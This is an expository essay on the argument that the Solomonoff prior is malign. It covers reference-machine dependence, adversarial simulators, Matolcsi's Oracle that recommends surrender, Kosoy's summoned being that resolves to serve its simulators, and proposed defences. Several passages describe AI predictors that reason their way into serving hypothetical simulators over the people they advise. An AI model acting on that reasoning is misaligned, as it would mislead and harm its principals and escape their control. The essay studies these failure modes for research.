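Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, disprove the conjecture for some universal priors. They construct a random sequence α and a hypothesis ρ, and compare any universal prior M with the half-and-half average of M and ρ. The average is also universal, because it never falls below half of M. On a non-vanishing fraction of steps, at least one of the two priors gives a probability that differs from one half by more than a fixed amount, so at least one of them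 does not converge to one half.

Such a prior can keep deviating without unlimited loss because its gains offset its losses. A predictor that gives one bit a probability of 60 per cent does as well as one that always gives 50 per cent if that bit comes up about 55 per cent of the time. A real coin would almost certainly not produce such a pattern forever, so the failure has probability zero and poses no practical danger. In 2007, Hutter and Muchnik did not know whether every universal prior fails on some random sequence. They found a predictor that converges on every random sequence, but it is not universal.

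### A one-bit code for Adversaria

A critic can strengthen the adversarial hypothesis directly by choosing the machine. In the version of the invented ledger that favoured the honest hypothesis, the honest program took 1,000 bits and the adversarial one took 1,010, of which 60 described Adversaria's laws.

Now define a new machine V. If the first input bit is a 1, V treats the remaining bits exactly as the old machine U would. If the first bit is a 0, V starts with Adversaria's laws already in place and reads everything else about Adversaria from the remaining bits. V is universal, since it can run any program for U at a cost of one extra bit. As long as the other entries in the ledger stay the same, the new lengths are

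honest: 1,000 + 1 = 1,001 bits;

adversarial: 1,010 − 60 + 1 = 951 bits.

On U, the adversaries were ten bits behind, and the probability of the false bit was about 0.1 per cent. On V they are 50 bits ahead, which gives them odds of about a quadrillion to one, so the probability of the false bit is practically 1.

This change barely affects the error bound. V's prior assigns every string at least half the probability that U's prior does, so its total log loss is at most one bit greater. Almost all of the 1,000 bits of loss on U come before the decisive step, while on V about 951 bits come before it and the other 50 at the step itself.

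A one-bit code for Predictoria's laws, which took 300 bits, would similarly shorten the honest program, to 701 bits, but it could reduce the adversarial total by the same amount. In the earlier model, the adversaries divide their efforts among possible targets in proportion to the targets' honest weights. Predictoria is simpler on the new machine, so it receives a larger share. If most important uses of M are in other universes, choosing the data now takes 540 bits instead of 840, and the adversarial total is 711. The honest hypothesis still leads by ten bits.

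A critic could go further and give the entire adversarial program the code 0, so that it takes one bit while the honest hypothesis takes 1,001. The construction also works without a civilisation. Take any computable sequence and any step T, and let w be a program that prints the sequence correctly before T and the wrong bit at T. On a machine where w has a one-bit code, the prior gives the wrong bit a probability of at least about one half, and close to 1 if the data before T are complex. So for every computable sequence and every step, some reference machine produces a decisive error at that step.

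The invariance theorem limits such changes only by the length of the translation between machines. If translating takes 200 bits in each direction, one hypothesis's weight may rise by a factor of 2^200 while its rival's falls by the same factor, so the odds between them can change by a factor of up to 2^400.

The next table shows how few bits a harmful machine may add to ordinary programs. The figures for the first two machines follow from upper bounds by Leike and Hutter.

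| Machine | Effect | Extra bits for an ordinary program | What a description of the machine must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled actions, with a lifetime of 1,000 steps | All actions look equally good | 1,000 | The old machine and the number 1,000 |
| Dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 | The agent obeys π | 7 | The old machine, π and ε |
| One-bit code for Adversaria's laws | The adversaries lead by 50 bits | 1 | The old machine and the 60-bit laws |

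### Whether bad machines count against the prior

These constructions refute the claim that any universal machine will do. Hutter's bounds hold on every machine, but they concern total loss, and an agent can have low total loss yet make a decisive error or follow an absurd policy forever. After Leike and Hutter's results, AIXI has no known optimality property that is both non-trivial and independent of the machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard.

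A defender can answer that nobody would choose such a machine. Whoever builds the machine with the one-bit code for w must already have a program for the data, and someone with that program doesn't need induction. In practice, people choose the machine before they see the data. The order of choices therefore affects what a counterexample proves. Leike and Hutter find a bad machine for each policy, whereas Christiano argues that the prior is malign on machines that people choose in good faith.

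The answer is weaker against the one-bit code for Adversaria's laws, because someone could choose a similar machine without meaning harm. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so a theorist who likes its simplicity might build the reference machine on it. If Adversaria ran on the same rules, encoding its laws would then take very few bits.

To exclude bad machines, the defender needs a criterion other than whether a machine gives unwelcome results. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. This rule would exclude the machine with scrambled actions if the lifetime is long, but it may still allow the dogmatic machine, which adds only seven bits to ordinary programs and has a fairly short description when π is simple. The rule also presupposes a standard machine, so the problem of choosing one remains.

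### The case for naturalness

The strongest evidence that M is a natural object is that very different definitions lead to it. Solomonoff's definition by coin flips and Levin's definition as a mixture of hypotheses agree up to a constant factor. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves that the two definitions give exactly the same class of priors, apart from the value at the empty string.

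One direction of the proof holds because a universal machine starts by reading the description of another machine. For the other direction, we start with the weights and build a machine that has them. To give a hypothesis a weight of 3/8, for example, we assign it one code of two bits and another of three, since 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8. The machine reads a code and then behaves like the corresponding hypothesis. If the weights add up to at most 1 and are computable from below, we can use a standard theorem to construct codes of the right lengths for all hypotheses at once, with no code a prefix of another.

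Some theorists use a third definition, under which a universal prior is any function in Levin's class that dominates all the others. Wood and colleagues show that the set of these functions is strictly larger than the set of Solomonoff priors. Every Solomonoff prior loses some weight at each step to programs that print the data so far and then stop, and the lost share is at least c × 2^(−K(n)) after n bits. A dominant function need not lose any weight at the first step. For example, we can build a new function from any dominant one by giving 0 and 1 a probability of exactly one half each as the first bit and using the original function for the remaining bits. The new function still dominates every function in Levin's class, but no universal machine produces it.

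The convergence theorems require only dominance, so Wood and colleagues ask whether the extra properties of Solomonoff priors benefit induction, and they leave the question open. Their equivalence theorem offers support to both sides in a dispute about bad machines. It shows that the class of priors is natural, but the class also contains V's prior, and a critic can use the same proof to build a machine for almost any weights.

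Dominance and long-run agreement support naturalness in a similar way. Every Solomonoff prior dominates every other, and on data from a computable source all of them converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities, and therefore to one another. However, these theorems do not guarantee that two priors agree at any particular step. In the example, the priors of U and V satisfy all these theorems but disagree almost completely at the decisive step.

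The commenter who predicted that any formal version of the Adversaria scenario would fail did so because Solomonoff induction seemed to him too natural and robust for such a counterexample to break. The history of the self-referential counterexamples partly supports his view. The sequence that always contradicts M seemed to refute the error bound, but it turned out not to be computable.

In other cases, experts found a property natural and expected it to hold, but were wrong for at least some universal priors. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, theorists wrongly conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment. Convergence on all random sequences also seemed plausible, and Hutter and Muchnik report that the standard textbook on the subject and a later paper both contained an erroneous proof of it.

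The argument from naturalness is good evidence only about properties close to those that theorists have proved, such as not making endless errors on computable data. A single decisive error is a different matter because it depends on program lengths, and the adversaries can have the shorter program even in a natural formalism.

### The free parameter

In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai finds it confusing that a formal version of Occam's razor should have a "free parameter", the reference machine. He wonders whether our inability to remove it means that complexity is subjective.

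A commenter illustrated the difficulty with Maxwell's equations, which describe continuously varying electric and magnetic fields. A Turing machine works with discrete symbols, so a program for these equations must first describe how to do continuous mathematics. That description adds only a constant to the program's length, but a theory about a grid of cells does not need it. The commenter thought every language has some such bias, with Turing machines favouring cellular automata like the Game of Life, English favouring explanations in terms of minds, and other languages perhaps favouring continuous mathematics.

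This matters for Adversaria because the usual reference machine is not neutral between its possible laws and ours. A bias towards cellular automata shortens the part of the adversarial program that describes Adversaria. In the earlier model, the comparison depended only on the length of that part and the saving from ignoring unimportant data.

Another commenter suggests looking for the shortest program that outputs all the theories we already accept as well as the new one, rather than the new theory alone, so that the prior can learn a suitable language. If ten theories use the same 200 bits of continuous mathematics, the program includes those bits only once, an average of 20 bits per theory. A long record of data has the same effect in Solomonoff induction, since a successful program can reuse what it has already described. But this does not help us choose between two programs that both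 reproduce the whole record.

The first commenter also imagined a space of programming languages in which the distance between two languages is the length of the interpreter that translates between them. Someone compared this to finding the stationary distribution of a Markov process. A Markov process moves at random between states, and its stationary distribution gives the long-run proportion of time it spends in each.

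Müller had already worked out this idea in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. His intuition was that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so he studied universal computers that emulate one another at random. Suppose there are only two computers, A and B, and A needs two bits to emulate B while B needs five bits to emulate A. With coin flips as input, the process switches from A to B with probability 1/4 and from B to A with probability 1/32. In the long run it spends 8/9 of its time as B and 1/9 as A. B gets the greater weight because it is easier to emulate, so nobody has to decide beforehand which computer is natural.

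With infinitely many computers, a process may have no such long-run proportions. A random walk along an endless line, for example, spends a vanishing share of its time at any given point. Müller proves that the process on the set of all universal computers has no stationary distribution. He also gives a physical interpretation of this failure, which he thinks suggests that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail too.

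His theorem rules out one method, and he only suggests the wider claim. He also shows that considering only a subclass of computers can remove some of the dependence on the machine. Leike and Hutter call his attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, though they still hope that their bad machines can guide the search for good ones.

A defender of M may only need to specify a set of reasonable machines, rather than a unique one, and show that the honest hypothesis wins on all of them. If translations within the set take at most 200 bits in each direction, a lead of more than 400 bits on one machine guarantees a lead on every other. A critic can use the same test to show that a rival hypothesis wins on all of them. A lead of 10 or 20 bits, like those in the invented ledger, is too small to guarantee a lead on other machines.

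### Simplicity or computability

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that the convergence of Solomonoff's predictors does not justify Occam's razor. These predictors favour data with short descriptions and provably converge to the truth on every computable source, which seems to show that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. One might use this reasoning to defend M's weights, whatever the machine, by saying that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief.

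His argument uses the equivalence theorem of Wood and colleagues, which shows that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that give positive weight to every hypothesis computable from below, with weights that are themselves computable from below. Any Bayesian mixture converges to the truth if it gives the true hypothesis positive weight, whether or not it favours simple hypotheses. The convergence proof therefore relies on the assumption, built into M, that the source is computable in this weak sense, and doesn't need short programs to have more weight.

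The machine V illustrates his point. Its prior favours a universe, Adversaria, that is complicated relative to U but simple relative to V, because V encodes Adversaria's laws in one bit. The convergence theorem holds for both machines' priors. Choosing a machine means choosing a prior over the computable hypotheses, and calling the favoured hypotheses simple gives no independent reason to believe them.

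Sterkenburg compares this with the case of Carnap, who first looked for a single logical measure of confirmation and later accepted a family of them with one adjustable number, λ. When there are two possible outcomes and k of n trials have been successes, the probability that the next trial is a success is (k + λ/2)/(n + λ). After ten successes in ten trials, this is about 92 per cent if λ is 2, which is Laplace's rule, and about 55 per cent if λ is 100. Solomonoff similarly considered the dependence on the machine "a serious flaw in the concept" for a long time, but came to accept the choice as a way of expressing what one already believes.

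Simplicity can still be partly defended, because any prior must favour it in a loose sense. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most 2^k hypotheses can have a weight of 2^(−k) or more. Since there are infinitely many hypotheses, all but finitely many must have very little weight, and on every machine these include the hypotheses that need sufficiently long programs. But this bound allows up to 2^1000 hypotheses to have weights of at least 2^(−1000), so it does not determine whether an adversarial hypothesis of 980 bits deserves more belief than an honest one of 1,000.

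One can also accept Sterkenburg's conclusion and still value the theory for its assumption of computability, which he regards as the theory's central and philosophically interesting element. This assumption is much weaker than those of most statistical methods. But it does not favour either hypothesis in the dispute about Adversaria, since both are computable.

### Convergence without computability

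Defenders of M usually answer the problem of the reference machine by arguing that predictions based on different machines agree in the long run. They usually answer the problem of uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations. These answers conflict, because the approximations need not agree in the long run.

Suppose p is a computable approximation to M whose probabilities add up to 1. Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence s on which p never assigns the next bit a probability above one half. Let p′ be the equal-weight average of p and the hypothesis that the data will be s, so p′ is also computable. If the data do follow s, p gives the first ten bits a probability of at most 1/1,024, while the hypothesis s gives them a probability of 1. From then on, p′ gives each next bit of s a probability above 99.9 per cent, approaching 100 per cent as the data accumulate, while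 p never goes above 50 per cent on the same data.

Both could be designed to approximate M. For example, p might run programs within limits on length and running time that grow with the data, and p′ might do the same on a machine where a short, fast program prints s. Even on a single machine, two ways of setting the limits can cause the same kind of disagreement. But all Solomonoff priors eventually learn s.

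Each acceptable approximation gives zero probability to at least one computable sequence. If all of them had to give positive probability to the same sequences, all of them would exclude the same computable sequences. They would then be assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which M was supposed to avoid.

A defender might reply that M is the reasoner's true prior and that the approximations are only tools for estimating it. Disagreement between two approximations would then mean only that at least one is inaccurate. This reply works if a physical reasoner can meaningfully hold an uncomputable prior, but it is unclear what would make such a prior the reasoner's own when all of their predictions come from a computable procedure.

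Improving the approximation by a computable rule does not help, since the whole procedure is still one computable predictor. The defender can reasonably hope that the sequences on which this predictor fails never occur in practice, but the convergence theorem does not support that hope.

Subjective Bayesians, who think a prior expresses a person's own assumptions, can accept all of this. They never expected evidence to make people with incompatible assumptions agree, and they see the reference machine as another way to state a prior. They give up the claim that M has special authority. If M defined on someone's machine gives Adversaria most of its weight, that person can't defend that belief by saying the prior is universal, because other universal priors give Adversaria almost none.

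## Whether believing in the adversaries would be a mistake

Suppose a critic proves that, on a machine that nobody objects to, the adversarial hypotheses outweigh the honest one by a thousand to one. People in Predictoria who rely on M would then be almost certain that someone in Adversaria is producing their data. This counts against M only if they should believe something else.

### If the weights are right, there is no attack

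Wyeth used to think it would be right to believe in the adversaries. As he recalls in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he assumed that M handles evidence properly, so its probabilities should track reality. A real attack would have to make us believe something our evidence doesn't support, and he thought M wouldn't do that.

Suppose 1,001 people have had exactly the same experiences. One lives in Predictoria, where the next bit will be a 1. The others live in simulations whose owners are about to make it a 0. Anyone who knows this, but doesn't know which of these people they are, should expect a 0 with probability 1,000/1,001. The person in Predictoria will be wrong despite having reasoned correctly.

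This example counts people, but M assigns weights to programs, so Wyeth's defence works only if those weights correctly measure how likely each situation is. The convergence theorems don't show that they do. A commenter on Wyeth's essay illustrated this by describing the simulators' influence as a trade, which is fair if the prior is correct but a swindle if the prior gives slightly simpler universes far too much weight.

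For example, suppose the adversarial hypothesis is ten bits shorter than the honest one, so it is 1,024 times as probable under M. Adversaria's inhabitants want people in Predictoria to hand over their whole universe, and they promise everyone they simulate a reward worth 1 per cent of a universe for agreeing. Under M, agreeing has an expected gain of about 0.01 universes and an expected loss of about 0.001, so it seems worthwhile. Someone who thinks ten bits of simplicity shouldn't matter, and gives the two hypotheses even odds, would refuse because they expect to gain 0.005 universes and lose 0.5.

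Wyeth replied that experience should correct a mistaken prior. The commenter answered that a simulation produces the same experiences as the real thing until the two diverge, and by then the person may have given their universe away. The two people therefore can't learn from the data which of them has the right odds before they have to decide.

### The same argument without M

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument needs no special facts about Solomonoff induction. His example is an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory from humanity. People ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any ordinary calculation, humanity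 would win the war and the president would be pleased.

But the Oracle considers that it might be in a simulation. Simulating only the Oracle and its observations would take little computation, so there could be millions of such simulations for every real decision of this kind. Someone might run them to influence Oracles elsewhere. The Oracle estimates what such simulators would want and finds that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values. It expects the simulators to show it a satisfied president if it recommends giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war, so it predicts that giving in will have the better result.

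The argument has these premises:

1. People base an important decision on a predictor's probabilities for what it will observe.
2. Some civilisations can cheaply simulate the predictor at such a moment, and want to influence decisions like this one.
3. The predictor gives its simulated situations much more total weight than its real one.
4. It can estimate, better than chance, what the simulators want.
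5. The simulators make its later observations depend on its answer.

Therefore, the predictor's answer favours what the simulators want.

Program length is not part of any of these premises and is used only as one way to support premise 3. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, in which case comparing their numbers is uninformative. The Oracle needs weights that add up to 1, which M can provide. Matolcsi finds it intuitive to give simpler universes more weight, but strange to give simpler places within a universe more weight. A friend who accepts weighting places this way told him that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have been "a great benefit to our souls", because people near a conspicuous event are easier to specify and so get more weight.

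Matolcsi also thinks it's a distraction to debate whether M is computable or whether civilisations can arise from very short programs. He says that if those versions of the argument fail, the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. This works for an Oracle that counts its copies, but it doesn't work in general for M, because a trillion simulations that each need a 40-bit number have no more combined weight than one that needs no number. His argument therefore shows that replacing M wouldn't by itself protect a predictor, since other priors can satisfy premise 3, but it doesn't show that M satisfies premise 3.

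### The Oracle's probability and everyone else's

Matolcsi gives two explanations for what went wrong, and both matter for Wyeth's earlier view. The first is that the Oracle and the people it advises should have different probabilities. A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle replies that this would be a good argument if he existed, but it has only heard one sentence from him.

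The farmer and the Oracle may both be reasoning correctly. The farmer knows that he has a life, which a simulation of the Oracle alone wouldn't contain, and the Oracle can't have this evidence. So the farmer would be making a mistake if he adopted the Oracle's probabilities, even if they are right for the Oracle. Someone in Predictoria who consults M may be in the same position as the farmer, with evidence about their own existence that the camera's data don't include.

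Matolcsi thinks the second problem did more harm. People asked for a probability when they should have asked about expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real decision affects a trillion times as much as each simulated one. The probability of being in a simulation is about 99.9999 per cent, yet the real decision accounts for all but about a millionth of what is at stake. Someone who cares about the total effect of their choice should act almost as if the simulations didn't exist.

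He applies this to himself. While writing about simulations, he believed he was probably in a short one and might see a message of thanks in the sky before it ended. But he wouldn't bet a friend $100 that the message would appear, because the winnings would be worthless if the simulation was about to end.

This solution depends on what a person values. Simulators could offer large rewards in their own universe, although Matolcsi answers that making good decisions in that outer universe would matter even more. He admits he has no good advice for a selfish person. In a discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano made a related proposal to choose actions by their expected utility and use induction only to estimate it. Malign hypotheses might then dominate predictions of his own experiences without dominating what he considers morally valuable. But he added that the problem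 returns if we use induction from experience to define the utility function, for instance by learning from data what some person wants.

### Steiner's estimate

In *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal* (2022), Charlie Steiner writes that his initial intuition was that M isn't particularly malign. He expected a pigeonhole problem in which any reference machine would have too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple worlds to do the manipulating.

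However, M is a weighted sum over worlds, not a count of them. Suppose one adversarial program takes 900 bits before its inhabitants choose a target, and there are a million targets whose honest programs take 1,000 bits each. If the inhabitants divide their efforts equally, specifying a target adds about 20 bits, so they reach each one at about 920 bits, 80 fewer than its honest program takes. A few simple worlds can therefore influence many complicated ones, provided the total weight of the complicated ones is small enough.

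Steiner used what he calls wild estimates to compare two kinds of program. One reproduces our observations by reasoning straightforwardly about the physical world, and the other simulates a different world full of agents who want to manipulate us. To his surprise, the comparison convinced him that the prior is malign, though he still considered this no big deal.

Matolcsi also doubts that the problem matters in practice, at least in the medium term, because honest Oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons. But since nobody can run M, it could be harmless and still give the wrong odds, so its harmlessness wouldn't show that it is the ideal of inductive reasoning.

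### A reasoner that has to explain who it is

In her review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy gives a reason to think the odds are wrong. She blames the Cartesian form of the hypotheses, which need a "bridge rule" to translate the state of a universe into one observer's data. The bridge rule is the same thing as the pointer, and Kosoy thinks malign hypotheses get more weight because their bridge rule is shorter.

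She illustrates this with a story. A highly intelligent being wakes up without memories in a chalk circle, where seven wizards have summoned it to save their world. It wants to help whoever summoned it, and it soon understands the laws of this world better than the wizards do. But it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. So it develops "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations want. It discovers that many of them would simulate a world like this one from the summoned being's point of view, which would explain why it finds itself as that being. It concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and prepares to serve them.

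According to Kosoy, the problem arises for any reasoner that meets three conditions:

1. It favours simple explanations.
2. It is Cartesian, so its hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations.
3. It can reason well enough to work out metacosmology.

Xu thought M's odd notion of simplicity was partly to blame, and hoped that a penalty for running time might help. Kosoy disagrees, because a reasoner with a different notion of simplicity can still meet all three conditions. She thinks no powerful reasoner can avoid the first condition, and that it would be very dangerous to rely on the third not holding. She therefore thinks a robust defence probably has to remove the second.

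Kosoy and Christiano both extend the argument to priors that nobody writes down, such as the one implicit in how a neural network learns from data. Kosoy says her first condition makes the problem general enough to include neural networks. Xu reports that Christiano uses roughly the same argument to claim that the implicit prior of neural networks is also likely to generalise catastrophically. These claims are informal. Kosoy says a formal analysis would have to deal with reasoners that can't simulate the universes they reason about, and her review leaves this for later.

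### When a simulation would explain something

Kosoy doesn't think that belief in simulators is always a mistake. Suppose metacosmology explained the exact value of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, as the value simulators like to use. If no other theory explained it, she says, we would have real evidence of a simulation. In her story, however, the simulation explains only why the reasoner has a particular point of view, and nothing about the laws of nature. So the dispute with Wyeth's earlier view depends on whether the reasoner's point of view needs explaining, and whether a hypothesis should lose weight for failing to explain it.

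Kosoy and Appel describe a further symptom of the Cartesian form, which involves no adversary. Suppose a hypothesis predicts that the laws of physics will change when every pixel of the camera turns black. A black image is very simple to describe in terms of the data, so the exception adds few bits and the hypothesis keeps a noticeable weight. Physically, though, the image might be black only because someone has put a towel over the lens, which is a complicated arrangement of matter with no special place in physics. Kosoy and Appel consider it irrational to be very uncertain about what happens next, since "Throwing a towel on the camera should not break physics."

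They also argue that a Cartesian reasoner can't make proper use of theories about its own origin. We believe the theory of evolution partly because it explains why we exist, and we then use it to predict, for example, that bacteria will develop resistance to antibiotics. A Cartesian reasoner takes its own existence for granted, so such a theory has nothing to explain. This is compatible with Kosoy's story, in which the being looks for an explanation of who it is. The being does so to shorten the description of where its data come from, not to explain how minds like its own come to exist.

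In the discussion of Kosoy's review, a commenter asked what she would believe if she spent enough time on metacosmology. The commenter argued that if she would believe in the simulators, she should side with them, and if not, an intelligent machine shouldn't believe in them either. Kosoy replied that the attack depends on one's point of view, so it may convince the summoned being but not a milkmaid, whom simulators have little reason to target. Matolcsi uses the farmer to make the same point. We therefore can't test the Oracle's belief by asking whether we would share it.

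### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth came to accept the part of this diagnosis that concerns M. He writes in his essay that Solomonoff induction has no bias towards hypotheses in which an agent or a computer is making the predictions. Yet we know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it. Ignoring this seems unreasonable, and he now thinks adversaries could take advantage of it. He adds that someone who thinks about security should expect such an oversight to be exploitable, even before knowing how.

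Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to an argument for intelligent design, which he shortens to "I think, therefore God exists." In this argument, a person who believes that mind and matter are separate finds it unlikely that they are a conscious being and not a rock. A conscious creator who cares about conscious beings would explain it. The person therefore tries to work out what the creator wants and obeys, in case the creator overturns the natural order as a punishment.

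The two arguments have the same structure. The creator corresponds to Adversaria, the creator's interest in minds to the simulators' interest in decision-makers, and the punishment to the simulators' interventions. Wyeth used to think that Occam's razor ruled out both arguments and that Solomonoff induction wouldn't accept either. He now thinks it gives more weight to this reasoning than we might, because a Cartesian reasoner would find it surprising to be running inside a robot.

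But this surprise is appropriate in one sense, because a robot in a computable universe can only run an approximation to M, and the malign prior argument may or may not apply to that approximation. On this reading, a person in Predictoria makes the mistake by adopting M's odds as their own, despite knowing that they are a physical reasoner and that M's weights don't reflect this.

More data wouldn't correct the mistake, even if the camera showed the robot's own arms every day, because the honest and adversarial programs both predict those pictures. The knowledge that a physical reasoner is making the predictions has to come from the prior or the form of the hypotheses.

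### Hypotheses without an observer

Kosoy and Appel propose a theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which a hypothesis is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world, rather than a description of a stream of observations. Different hypotheses may describe the physical world in different terms, such as fields or cells on a grid.

An infra-Bayesian reasoner represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian uses, and judges each plan by the highest expected loss it has under any distribution in the set. Kosoy and Appel prefer this approach because the true hypothesis may be too complex for the reasoner to include among its hypotheses.

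The theory treats programs and physics together because a physical process can determine what a program outputs. Suppose the physical world consists of a single dial, and a program R prints either 0 or 1. In one hypothesis, the dial always points to whatever R prints. We can't imagine R printing something different without also moving the dial, so under the theory, this world runs R. In another hypothesis, the dial points to 0 whatever R prints. We can imagine R printing something different while the dial stays where it is, so nothing in this world shows that anyone ran R. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform applies this kind of test to all the programs at once to determine which facts about them the physical world contains.

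One of these programs is the reasoner's own source code, which takes a history of observations as input and returns an action. The reasoner is located wherever the physical world runs this code, and its observations are the code's inputs. The hypothesis therefore doesn't need a separate pointer to the reasoner, although the theory assumes that the reasoner knows its own code. On this theory, the summoned being is not a milkmaid, because no milkmaid runs its code.

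The invented ledger gives a rough idea of what this could achieve. Without the 650-bit pointer, the honest hypothesis takes 350 bits instead of 1,000. Adversaria's laws, starting conditions and willingness to try take 134 bits. If its inhabitants also have to use the full 350 bits to single out Predictoria's laws and starting conditions, they need 484 in total, and their lead of 20 bits becomes a deficit of 134. They can still reduce the deficit by ignoring universes where nobody bases important decisions on this prior, and they would win if that saved more than 134 bits.

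Kosoy and Christiano disagreed about how much this remaining saving matters. Kosoy said that dropping the bridge rules doesn't eliminate malign hypotheses but does remove their astronomical advantage. A cautious reasoner could then take the precaution of acting only when every reasonably probable hypothesis agrees. Christiano answered that this precaution fails if malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight. For it to work, the honest hypothesis must be at most about 30 bits behind, and he doubted that removing the bridge rules was enough to ensure this. He also expected reflective oracles to leave the problem unchanged. Neither calculated the remaining difference.

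The theory also restricts what a reasoner can value. If value depended on physical states, each hypothesis would need a rule to translate its description of physics into things the reasoner cares about. That would be another bridge rule, which adversaries could exploit in the same way. Kosoy and Appel therefore assign value to the computations that the physical world runs. The relevant computation for a selfish reasoner is its own code, while for one that wants diamonds it is a simulation of the physics that defines them. They acknowledge that the theory seems to impose some odd constraints on what a reasoner can want, so adopting it involves more than correcting a mistake about evidence.

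Kosoy and Appel give exact definitions for finite sets of programs, observations and physical states over a finite period of time. They also prove basic properties of the bridge transform, such as that two ways of combining hypotheses with different descriptions of physics give the same result. They had not yet proved improved regret bounds, which limit how far a learner falls short of the best policy. Kosoy also suspects that an agreement theorem holds, under which different physicalist reasoners in the same universe would arrive at the same beliefs. Such a theorem would close the gap between the Oracle and the farmer, but she has neither proved it nor stated it exactly.

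### Refusing to be influenced

Someone who can't replace the prior might still refuse to do what the adversaries want. A commenter on Wyeth's essay argued that simulators will only run a simulation if they expect to influence someone. They have no reason to simulate a person who would never give in, so such a person is probably not in their simulation. The commenter therefore saw this as a problem more for decision theory than for the theory of evidence.

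Another commenter answered that an agent needs a description of its situation before it can apply a decision theory. That description comes from its beliefs, which come from the prior. Malign hypotheses aren't labeled as such, and to the agent they are "just beliefs about the way the world is." Even the belief that some of its beliefs are part of an attack would have to come from the prior.

Suppose an agent's world model predicts that it will suffer terribly if it stays in a building. The reason might be a fire or a simulator's threat. If the agent ignored all predictions of harm, it would stay inside during a fire. To refuse only threats, it has to believe that a particular harm comes from someone responding to its policy, so the rejoinder is right that refusal depends on beliefs.

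Refusal can still be useful, since an agent's beliefs may be accurate enough for it to recognise some threats. The first commenter claimed that if an agent's policy ignores the simulators, the probability that they are simulating it is zero. But this only follows if all the simulators predict the policy correctly and have no other reason to run the simulation. Suppose adversarial hypotheses outweigh the honest one by 1,000 to 1, and 1 per cent of the adversarial weight is on simulators who would run the simulation whatever the agent's policy. Refusing removes the other 99 per cent, but the remaining adversaries still outweigh the honest hypothesis by 10 to 1. If they all punish refusal, the agent must still assign a probability of about 91 per cent to being punished for refusing.

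This reply requires reasoning about what would be true if the agent's own program made a different choice, and the commenter conceded that nobody has formalised such reasoning. The other participant couldn't work out which fact the agent was supposed to change.

Wyeth said that an agent using causal decision theory, which judges an action only by the effects it causes, would only "pay rent" to the universe it believes it is in. Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't avoid the problem if the agent believes it is in a simulation. If 99.9 per cent of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, the agent expects obedience to cause a reward and therefore obeys. Matolcsi's appeal to expected value is more promising because it explains why the simulated copies should have little influence on the choice, even if M's probabilities are accepted. But it works only if the stakes in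 reality outweigh the simulators' threats and promises.

### Whether simulation hypotheses predict anything

The commenter on Wyeth's essay denied that being in a simulation could tell us what the simulators want, because a simulator could show us anything. The simulation hypothesis would then be compatible with every possible observation, and so would support no particular conclusion.

This is correct if all we know is that someone is simulating us. But M divides that hypothesis among many specific programs with different weights, each of which outputs a definite continuation of the data. Suppose that all the programs with significant weight compute simulations, with three quarters of their weight on simulators who will show us a 0 next and a quarter on simulators who will show us a 1. M then gives the 0 a probability of 75 per cent, although simulators as a group could produce either bit.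 The objection would also apply to M as a whole, which includes a program for every computable sequence and so is compatible with any finite data. Yet M makes definite predictions because of how its weights are distributed.

The same commenter complained that the argument treats computation as scarce, although M doesn't penalise it. Computation is scarce for the simulators, who have limited resources in their own universe. Xu says that computing power they use to influence M isn't available for other things they value, so they might decide not to try.

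In practice, people in Predictoria might not be able to work out which side has more weight. But Matolcsi argues that all simulators would want us to give power to an AI that estimates what the possible simulators value and then serves those values. If he is right, a predictor could expect a reward for this decision without knowing what any particular simulator wants.
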